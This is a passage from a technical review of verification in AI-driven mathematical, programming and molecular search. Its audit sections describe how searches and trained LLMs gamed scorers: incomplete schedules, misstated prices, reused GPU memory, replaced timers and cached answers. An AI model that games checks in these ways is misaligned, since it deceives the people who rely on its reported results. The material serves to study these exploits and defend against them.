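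The second large test used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini selected 500 that looked interesting and suitable, and translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped because of a software upgrade. The agent proved 44 of the remaining 492, counting only those that a later manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven.

Working with mathematicians, the agent also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. It proved a faster convergence rate for a known optimisation algorithm. The users had not specified the algorithm's step schedule, so the agent searched for the schedule and the proof together.

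### How much the ratings helped

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent, which had only compiler feedback, also solved all nine. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than either basic version. On the other problems in the main comparison, the full agent was about half as cost-efficient. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made a clear difference on only two of these six problems.

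The choice of LLM mattered more. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with either of two smaller Gemini models, even with 100 attempts per problem. AlphaProof alone also solved none. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for the large search because, when they planned it, simple loops were still weak on competition problems. They attribute the basic agent's later success to better LLMs and the compiler's feedback, and expect the full agent's advantage to shrink further.

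This may be because a strong LLM can decide which approach to continue by reading its own sketch, the errors and the notes from earlier episodes, a decision that used to depend on partial credit. One result supports this explanation: when the full agent ran with only one copy of the prover, picking starting points from the rated database worked worse than continuing from the last sketch, as the basic agent does. The ratings seem to help mainly when several provers share their progress. They may also help weaker LLMs, but nobody ran the smaller models with ratings.

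The design of the comparison limits these conclusions:

- All nine problems were ones that the full agent had already solved. A problem that only the basic agent could solve would be missing, and so would the cost of the 344 failures. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved.
- The ratings came together with the shared database. No agent used the database with random ratings, which would have isolated the value of the ranking.
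- Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Moalla and colleagues provide some evidence from outside this set. Their agent, h1, has no ratings, shared database or second prover. They ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets marked open in the same collection of formal conjectures, and it settled eight. So a simple loop can solve problems that no more elaborate agent had already solved. The full agent was run on a different selection of 353 problems from that collection, with a different LLM, so comparing the two success rates cannot establish which design is better.

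They also repeated part of the original comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the nine Erdős problems, a single long attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full agent. Both averages leave out searches that found nothing, and including these raises h1's average to $138. On problem 125, all 16 attempts by h1 failed because Lean ran out of time, whereas the full agent can solve it. So partial credit, or something else in the full agent, still helped on at least one hard problem.

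### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation is wrong, the search can exploit the error by finding a valid proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) both use the word "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set, in the limit as N grows. This limit does not always exist. For example, numbers with an even number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 9,999 but only 9% of those up to 99,999, and the share keeps moving between these values as N grows. In such cases, mathematicians use an upper density, here 10/11, and a lower density, here 1/11. The full agent first proved versions of both problems that used natural density. Experts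 then changed the wording to lower density for problem 125 and upper density for problem 741(i), and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

One of the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version, but a numerical search then suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it was one. Moalla and colleagues found several faulty statements because h1 disproved them in a few lines. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

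Searching a large collection makes this problem worse, because faulty statements are often easier to settle than correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements (5%) are faulty, and an agent can settle half of these but only 2% of the correct ones. It would then report 44 solutions, of which 25 (57%) are for the wrong problem.

For the OEIS conjectures, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence produces the correct first few terms. This catches many errors, but not those that appear later in a sequence. For example, straight lines joining n points in general position on a circle divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 regions for n = 1 to 6. A faulty definition that produces powers of 2 would pass a test of the first five terms. Manual review of the proofs was therefore still necessary.

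### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematics is not yet available in Lean, so some systems write proofs in ordinary language and use an LLM to grade them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe the largest test of this approach on Erdős problems. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with a built-in LLM verifier, on all 700 problems then marked open in an online database. Mathematicians graded the answers the verifier accepted.

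| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the verifier accepted as possibly correct | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an interpretation that missed the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 200 accepted answers that could be graded, 68.5% were wrong. Nobody graded the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so the number of correct proofs it rejected is unknown.

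If a flawless proof checker had replaced the verifier, 63 of the 200 answers would have passed, but 50 of those would not have answered the intended problem. Aletheia misread many of these problems because it had not seen the database's list of definitions. In other cases, the published problem was faulty. Aletheia solved a non-trivial version of problem 75 that matched a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

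Novelty was even harder to establish. Of the 13 answers to the intended problems, five pointed to solutions already in the literature and four rediscovered known solutions. The other four seemed to be new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. The count of seemingly new answers was once nine, but it fell as experts found earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot detect misread problems or unacknowledged earlier work.

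Experts can also disagree about a proof written in ordinary language. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, four accepted it and the fifth considered an appeal to "standard comparison theorems" too vague. They never reached agreement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that later translated the paper based on this result into a complete Lean proof of 8,513 lines, in which no such step depends on a grader's judgement.

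An LLM grader's scores can also serve as the reward for training another LLM. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or 0 if it had a fatal error. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so it could invent faults in a flawed proof and still get the full reward if its score matched the expert's.

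To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults listed by the verifier exist and justify its score. They trained the meta-verifier on expert ratings of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise these ratings, so they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

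The LLM that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. The table gives the rewards when the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the written assessment:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the LLM gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
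| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Reporting an error always gets a higher reward than hiding one that the verifier finds, but a proof with an error that the verifier misses still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to grade.

For the hardest problems, their search starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. A single grade can take only three values, but the average of 64 grades can take 129, which gives a finer score that can guide the search. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts examined the best proofs and found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

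If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching an error, a flawed proof passes all 64 checks about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it passes about half the time. If the verifier can never detect the error, the proof always passes, however many checks the search runs.

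## Audits of finished searches in mathematics and programming

Checking a winning candidate with a different measure might reveal an error that the original verifier would miss however many times it was run. In mathematics and programming, people can often recompute the true objective, for example by counting the transactions in a schedule or proving that a set of equations has a solution, and this cross-check can settle whether the candidate is valid.

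### Scorers that accepted unfinished work

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited 600 finished runs of LLM-driven search. They ran each of three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with GPT-5 mini and 200 iterations per run. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The last column of the table compares the best program from a search with the best program the same LLM wrote without search.

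| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's lead fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times |
| Cloudcast (sending data between clouds) | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's lead fell from 1.08 times to 1.05 times |
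| PRISM (scheduling LLM servers) | A system that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because the comparison had always excluded such programs |
| Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each | None |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evaluators for this problem and for circle packing check that the output is valid before scoring it.

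The winning program used the transaction exploit in only 3 of 120 runs (2.5%), but people usually report the best result of many runs. If each run had an independent 2.5% chance of ending in this exploit, there would be a 64% chance of seeing it in at least one of 40 runs. Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, so choosing the runner-up instead of the winner would not have avoided it.

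Oved and colleagues found the best valid program in a run by going through its programs in order and re-running one only if its recorded score beat the best valid score so far. This took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. They dropped three runs in which all the leading programs used the exploit.

In Cloudcast, each plan comes with its own description of the network, and the simulator calculates the cost from that description instead of from the network the program received. A plan can therefore deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. Re-running the program doesn't reveal the error, because the simulator returns the same false cost every time. Counting deliveries doesn't reveal it either, because none are missing. Oved and colleagues caught this exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the original. A cross-check can catch an error only if it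 doesn't rely on the part of the calculation that contains the error.

### Whether the score guides the search

The audit also allowed a fair comparison between evolution and *independent sampling*, in which the LLM writes every program from the task description alone. Both methods use the score to pick the best program at the end, but only evolution also uses it to choose parents. If choosing parents by score helps the search, evolution should find better programs than sampling on the same budget.

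Earlier comparisons usually gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs, which favours evolution. Its prompts contain earlier programs, so one proposal uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text that an LLM reads and writes), while an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. With 40 million tokens, evolution can make about 1,500 proposals at 27,000 tokens each, while independent sampling can produce 8,000 samples at 5,000 each.

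With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution scored at most 5% better than sampling on 12 of the 15 pairs, including one where it scored slightly worse. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second LLM on each task. The table gives the ratio of evolution's best score to sampling's best score, as a range over the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second LLM |
|---|---|---|
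| Heilbronn problem | 1.23 to 1.28 | 1.17 to 1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 to 1.05 | 1.53 to 1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.15 to 1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.06 to 1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Improving good programs clearly helps on the Heilbronn problem. On the other tasks, a ratio close to 1 could mean that the score gives little guidance or that fresh samples already come close to the best possible result. The ratio depends on the length of the comparison, which covered only about a fifth of the recorded evolution. Evolution's scores were still rising, while the last doubling of the number of samples had added nothing on circle packing. The gain from evolution also depends on the LLM. On Cloudcast, it was almost nothing with GPT-5 mini and more than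 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A small percentage can be a large improvement in mathematics. *GigaEvo* (2025), which presents another open-source evolutionary system, reports a total radius of 2.636 for 26 circles in a square, only 0.04% more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635. A 4% lead on circle packing may therefore be worth paying for.

Sampling removes both the selection by score and the chance to edit an earlier program, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Editing could help even if the search chose parents at random. Running the search with editing and randomly chosen parents would isolate the score's contribution, as it did in the maze experiment.

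### Cross-checks in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues used several kinds of cross-check in their work with AlphaEvolve. Each can catch some errors in the first measure but misses any errors that it shares with that measure.

| First measure | Cross-check | Errors it can catch | Errors they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | Rational arithmetic | Rounding errors | A wrong formula |
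| Area from a geometry library | Dense sampling of points | Faults in the library | Wrong shapes |
| A derived formula for the size of a set | Counts for several primes | Mistakes in the derivation | A set that lacks the required property at untested primes |
| A loss close to zero | Proof that an exact solution is nearby | A near miss with no exact solution | Equations that do not match the problem |

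The team compared floating-point and rational arithmetic on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where the aim was to make a function's last change of sign happen as early as possible. Floating-point arithmetic is fast but keeps only about 16 digits. Rational arithmetic is slower and stores every fraction exactly. The difference can matter even for a simple function such as

p(x) = (x − 1)(x² − 4x + 4 − 10^−20).

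The second factor is negative only within 10^−10 of x = 2, so the last change of sign is just above 2. A floating-point program stores 4 − 10^−20 as 4, which turns the factor into (x − 2)². This is never negative, so the program reports the last change of sign at 1. Rational arithmetic finds the correct one just above 2, but it would not help if the user had entered the wrong function. For a related problem on sphere packing, the team used extended precision and rational arithmetic in the scoring function itself.

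The Kakeya needle problem asks how to arrange thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. The evaluator computed the area with a geometry library, and the team checked it by dense sampling, testing many random or grid points to see what share lay inside a triangle. This would catch a serious fault in the library, but sampling has its own error. If the triangles cover 0.2 of a region of area 1, a million random points give a standard error of 0.0004, which is too large to confirm an improvement of 0.0001. Sampling also can't detect a corner that the program has put in the wrong place if both methods use the same corners. In the three-dimensional version, the team used random sampling as the score, so the same sampling could not also be used to check it.

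For Kakeya sets, the team asked Deep Think to derive a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's constructions and compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. The three-dimensional formula gives 53 for p = 5, which matches the published set. Such a comparison would normally reveal a mistake in one of the coefficients. But a proof is needed to show that the set contains a line in every direction for untested primes, because the formula and the count give only its size. In four dimensions, the comparison was impossible because Deep Think's formula left an unknown error of order p^(3/2). AlphaProof also couldn't handle the proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

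### From a small loss to an exact solution

A tiny loss alone doesn't prove that a solution exists. AlphaEvolve's loss for seven touching cylinders was about 10^−23. The equation x² + 10^−12 = 0 has no real solution, yet at x = 0 the square of its left side is 10^−24, which is even smaller.

Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai (2013), in *Seven mutually touching infinite cylinders*, proved that their own approximate arrangements had exact solutions nearby. They placed the first two cylinders at right angles and described the rest with 20 equations in 20 unknowns. They then used a program called alphaCertified, which is based on Newton's method, a standard way of improving an approximate solution step by step. The program multiplies two numbers:

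- the length of the next Newton step, which was 3.2 × 10^−12 for the first arrangement
- a measure of how strongly the equations curve near the approximate solution, which was 1.4 × 10^10.

A theorem guarantees that Newton's method converges to a nearby exact solution if the product is at most about 0.158. Here the product was 0.044. The program also certified that the solution was real, and a separate method based on interval arithmetic confirmed the result. The equations curve so strongly that the first arrangement passed only when its coordinates had at least 12 digits.

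This kind of proof depends on having the right equations. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a quantity that is zero when the lines are parallel. Bozóki and colleagues multiplied the equations by this quantity, so the new equations also hold for parallel lines at any distance. An exact solution could therefore still be false if two axes are parallel. Bozóki and colleagues excluded parallel axes from the start and computed the angles between the cylinders in both arrangements.

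A proof that no solution exists needs a different method. AlphaEvolve's failure to find eight equal cylinders that all touch one another only suggested that seven was the maximum. *Mutually touching cylinders* (2026) has since proved this with computer assistance. The same paper proves that at most ten cylinders of different radii can all touch one another, and describes the AlphaEvolve team's arrangement of nine as a numerical result.

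Using whole-number coordinates can remove rounding from the problem, because distances can then be compared with exact arithmetic. AlphaEvolve used such coordinates for kissing numbers, according to *GigaEvo*. If all the points are equally far from the origin and no two are closer together than that distance, the arrangement is valid after rescaling. In three dimensions, for example, the 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 all have a squared distance of 2 from the origin. The smallest squared distance between two of them is also 2, so 12 spheres fit.

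*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has raised the 11-dimensional record from AlphaEvolve's 593 to 604. The paper's own system found new records in 19 higher dimensions. Each comes with finite data that others can check independently, using exact arithmetic where possible and interval arithmetic for the remaining inequalities in dimension 25.

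### Sakana's CUDA kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which LLMs write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a standard software library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups, and that Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

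*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links one of Sakana's kernels to an exploit that reuses leftover memory. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs a reference program, which writes the correct answer to GPU memory.
2. The GPU software marks this memory as free but does not erase it.
3. The candidate asks for memory for its own answer and receives the same block.
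4. The candidate returns the block without calculating anything.
5. The evaluator compares the block with the reference answer and finds a perfect match.

A kernel that does nothing can pass a correctness check if the reference program has already left the answer in memory, and it gets an excellent score because it is very fast. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training an LLM to write kernels, describes the same flaw in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The fix was to run the candidate before the reference program, so that the answer is not yet in memory.

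Sakana's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the original speed-up was fake.

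Lange and colleagues' benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and times it in more than one way. On its tasks, the search achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for forward passes. Lange and colleagues also timed kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. At those sizes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex part of an image-recognition network kept it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the original failure to the lack of such a test, because the earlier benchmark had checked only particular input sizes while the claims covered every size.

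### Google's precautions

Google Cloud lists several ways to prevent exploits in AlphaEvolve. The table compares them with the cases above and with other exploits found in GPU programming.

| Precaution | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Answers that vary at random | Short schedules, false prices, leftover memory and stored answers |
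| Flag programs that finish in microseconds | Answers written into the program | Programs that tamper with the timer |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the LLM cannot see | Exploits based on reading the code | Exploits found by trial and error |
| Test winners on new data | Stored answers and tuning to particular inputs | Faults that the scorer repeats on every input |
| Ban certain commands and check that the fixed code is unchanged | Use of the banned commands and edits outside the permitted block | Tampering with permitted commands inside that block |

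Repeat runs are the weakest of these precautions here, because every exploit from the two audits would give the same result twice. Some kernels even score better when runs are repeated. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found that an LLM trained to write fast kernels learned to write ones that stored results under the input's memory address and returned them when the same address came up again. A better test puts new values at the same address, so the stored answer is wrong.

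Timing checks work only if the timer is reliable. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploits. In 3.3% of all submissions, the program had replaced a timing function so that it reported a shorter time. Another 2.5% moved work to a separate GPU queue that the timer did not cover. *CUDA-L1* recommends waiting for every queue to finish before stopping the timer. Rejecting any runtime below a few microseconds would also exclude many legitimate GPU kernels, so the limit should depend on the least time the hardware could need.

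Banning certain commands would not necessarily stop a program from replacing the timer. Google's list of banned commands includes "setattr", which changes part of an object, but an ordinary Python assignment can do the same.

Hiding the scoring code removes one source of information, but the search still learns from the scores. AlphaEvolve found the triangle-density exploit even though its prompt did not describe the problem.

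New data would expose a kernel that works only for the tested input sizes, but not the memory exploit, because the reference program leaves the correct answer in memory for new inputs too. A scheduler that leaves out 297 transactions can also leave out transactions from a new list. Google also recommends fixed random seeds, which make evaluations repeatable but give every candidate the same inputs, so the final test should use different seeds.

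The most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, at 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result afterwards. None of Google's precautions deals with this directly. To catch this exploit, a test has to check the precision of the calculation as well as the answer.

Google's list therefore helps against stored answers and random results, but most of its items leave the original scorer in place. The audits caught the remaining exploits by checking results against the original requirements, which meant counting all 300 transactions and comparing the submitted network with the real one. Users of AlphaEvolve should add a similar check in code that the candidate cannot change.

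### When a cross-check becomes part of the search

A cross-check that misses some exploits becomes less useful each time its results influence the search. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of exploits, and a user changes the search and tries again whenever the winner fails. If every winner is an exploit, the chance that one passes within ten tries is about 40%, even if the exploits get no better at passing. The chance can be higher if the search builds on programs that passed.

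Suppose an auditor checks a schedule by looking for 20 particular transactions out of the 300. This would catch the schedule with only three transactions. But if the user adds this check to the score, the search can satisfy it by scheduling only those 20. All the winning schedules then pass the check, so passing it no longer shows that a schedule is complete. Counting all 300 transactions avoids this problem, so the user can safely add that check to the score.

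The history of GPU benchmarks fits this pattern. Running the candidate kernel first closed the memory loophole in KernelBench, but other kernels hid work from the timer or stored old answers. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* collected 15 ways to exploit KernelBench from public reports. These reports involve different LLMs and search methods, so they don't prove that closing one loophole led a search to find another.

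Exact checks should therefore run inside the evaluator from the start. Oved and colleagues recommend that the search record how much of the task each candidate completes, which would have made all of their re-runs unnecessary. Approximate checks, such as samples of points or an LLM's assessment, are more useful when saved for the end. For example, Lange and colleagues tuned the prompts of their LLM verifiers on sets of 30 kernels and then tested them on about 20 others. If they had used the test results to improve the prompts, they would have needed new kernels for the next test.

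## Second measures in chemistry, biology and machine-learning research

A program can check whether a schedule is complete by counting its transactions, but finding out whether a new molecule blocks a protein requires making the molecule and testing it in a laboratory. A search that tries thousands of molecules therefore relies on a model's predictions. In machine-learning research, the score is a measurement, but on a limited sample of data. The second measure in these fields is often another prediction or another sample, which may share errors with the first.

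### Inflation by selection

Suppose a search scores 1,000 equally good candidates, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best candidate looks about 3.2 better than it is, because the search has picked the luckiest error. This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
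| Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Because candidates differ in quality, part of a high score usually reflects real quality. If true quality and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 above the average, with 2.3 of that due to quality and the rest to luck. Measuring every candidate four times and taking the mean halves the error. The best score then drops to about 3.6 above the average, but 2.9 of that is due to quality, so the search finds a better candidate.

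Measuring the winner a second time helps distinguish inflation from an exploit. The new measurement's error is unrelated to the one that got the winner selected, so inflation disappears on average, but an exploit, such as a GPU kernel that reuses leftover memory, scores high again.

Predictions from a trained model fall between the two. An LLM judge may score the same candidate differently each time, but a typical property predictor always gives a molecule the same number, so repeated scoring doesn't remove its errors, just as it doesn't remove an exploit. Many of these errors arose by chance during training, however, and training another model can change them. A new random seed changes the errors that come from the training procedure, and a new sample of data also changes those that come from the particular molecules in the first sample. Errors built into the method remain, for example if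 every model uses a description of molecules that omits their three-dimensional shape.

### Control scores

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment that separates these kinds of error. They used three datasets, one for each of the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, with molecules labelled as active or inactive against that protein. They split each dataset into two halves with the same share of active molecules and trained three random forests for each protein. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and here a molecule's score is the share of trees that predict it to be active.

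- The *optimisation score* comes from a model trained on the first half. The search tries to raise it.
- The *model control score* comes from a model trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- The *data control score* comes from a model trained on the other half.

A gap between the optimisation score and the model control score suggests quirks of one trained model, since both models learned from the same molecules. A gap between the optimisation score and the data control score can also come from quirks of the first half of the data. If all three scores rise together, the search has probably avoided both problems, but the three models could still share an error.

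Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each dataset. The optimisation score rose during the search, while the control scores ended lower than the optimisation score on average and sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of reading notes on the paper, the gap was larger for the data control score than for the other control score. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the scoring model, and suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

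Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and questioned this conclusion. The gap is evidence against the search only if ordinary molecules with a high optimisation score also have high control scores. To test this, they held out a tenth of each dataset from all three models and enlarged it tenfold with close chemical variants. No search had optimised these molecules, but among those with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score still differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average. On the EGFR data, the top molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and data control scores below 0.2.

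This is inflation by selection. Anyone who picks molecules by one model's score also picks that model's favourable errors, even from a fixed list.

Langevin and colleagues then estimated how much of the original gap this could explain. For each molecule that a search produced, they drew control scores at random from ordinary molecules with a similar optimisation score. These draws gave a range in which 95% of control scores should lie if the search had exploited nothing. The observed control scores did not fall below this range. The original result can therefore be explained without an exploit, though Langevin and colleagues point out that this does not rule one out. Few ordinary molecules score very high, so the range is least certain for the high-scoring molecules that a successful search produces.

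The models probably disagreed because they had little training data. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR dataset are active, so each model was trained on about 20 of them. The DRD2 dataset has 59 active molecules out of 842, and the JAK2 dataset has 140 out of 667.

For a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For the other task, they kept the JAK2 data but used larger forests with less detailed trees. The same three search methods now produced no major gap. However, the searches also started from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large database, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Putting similar molecules in both halves also makes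 the data control model less independent, because an error that affects one molecule in a pair probably affects the other.

On the ALDH1 task, the control scores followed the optimisation score, but one search method still produced molecules that a chemist would reject immediately. They were long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds and repeated nitrogen-rich rings, which Langevin and colleagues call "highly non drug-like".

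Both groups found that the optimisation score overstated the quality of the highest-scoring molecules, but they disagree about the cause. The test on ordinary molecules is the better first step, since it needs no search and shows in advance how far to trust a high score. Control scores during the search are still useful when there is enough data. With 40 active molecules, reserving half of them for a control model weakens the model that guides the search.

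### Later tests on molecules and DNA

*PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different type of model as the second measure. The system makes small changes to a starting molecule to improve one of its properties. A random forest helps choose the best five of at least 64 candidates, and a neural network called MiniMol scores those five for the published results. Both models learned from the same training molecules, so MiniMol can expose quirks of the random forest but may share errors that come from the data. The paper also analyses how well the two models agree on held-out and generated molecules.

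The correlation between two models' scores can be lower on generated molecules even if the search has not exploited any model errors. A search produces molecules with similarly high scores, and a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same size. For example, if the two models' scores are linearly related, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.47 when the first model's scores are spread only 40% as widely. Comparing generated molecules with ordinary ones that have the same score, as Langevin and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

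Changing the scoring model can also change which search method appears best. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) compared 12 methods for designing DNA and protein sequences. They trained the same scoring model five times with different seeds and ranked the methods under each version. For a fluorescent protein, three different methods came first across the five versions. Changing the scoring model's architecture made a larger difference. Two methods that ranked tenth and last under one architecture ranked first and second under another.

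On the DNA task, one method, BootGen, came first under all five seeds. Surana and colleagues attribute this to BootGen's ability to exploit the models' unreliable scores for sequences unlike the training data. If they are right, retraining the model five times did not prevent the exploit because every version had the same weakness.

That possibility limits what re-scoring with other models can establish. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) re-scored its generated molecules with two other types of model trained on the same data, and its method still ranked first. This makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on one model's quirks. However, the check does little to detect errors in the shared data, and the top-ranked method's molecules can still be worse than predicted.

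Another approach keeps the search close to the molecules the models were trained on. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) optimised three predicted properties of possible cancer drugs: activity against EGFR, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. Each predictor had a similarity threshold, and a molecule scored zero if its closest match in any predictor's training data fell below that predictor's threshold. Otherwise, its score was a weighted geometric mean of the three properties, so one very poor value pulled down the whole score.

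This hard gate creates a plateau if the thresholds are so high that no molecule satisfies all three. If they are too low, the gate admits molecules whose properties the models cannot predict reliably. The system therefore ran many searches with different thresholds and rated each search by how strict its thresholds were and how good its best molecules were predicted to be. It chose thresholds of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing, where 1 means an identical description.

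Without the gate, the predicted scores also improved, but the molecules drifted far from the training data and did not resemble known EGFR drugs. With the gate, many designs contained a ring structure typical of those drugs, and the search rediscovered an approved drug. The rediscovery is evidence independent of the models, because people have already tested the drug. But the gate is designed to favour such results, and it would also exclude a good drug of a new type.

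An easier precaution is to use the predictor only to rank finished molecules, not to guide the search. A 2026 review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, notes that models trained by reinforcement learning on a user-defined reward are still at risk of exploiting it. Ranking 64 finished molecules can inflate the best score by about 2.3 standard deviations of the predictor's error. A search can inflate it further, because it can test many thousands of molecules and derive new ones from those with the most favourable errors.

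### Protein design

Protein designers can compare predictions with laboratory results more often than most researchers can. In a typical project, a team designs a chain of amino acids that should fold into a chosen shape. The design is often a *binder*, a protein that attaches to a target protein. Before having any designs made, the team gives each sequence to a second program, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape from the sequence alone. The team discards a design if the prediction differs from the intended shape or comes with low confidence.

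A good filter can make a large difference. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that before AI-driven design, laboratory success rates for binders were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. According to *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, filtering with AlphaFold2 contributed to earlier successes with binders by raising the share of tested designs that worked.

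The antibody project used a weaker filter, adapted from another structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, and the team attributes the project's low success rates to this filter's limited power. One design, an antibody fragment against the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, had the right fold and attached to the right site but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, released after the design work, predicts the orientation found in the laboratory, so a filter based on it would have rejected the design. This is a single case, which the team examined after it knew the actual orientation.

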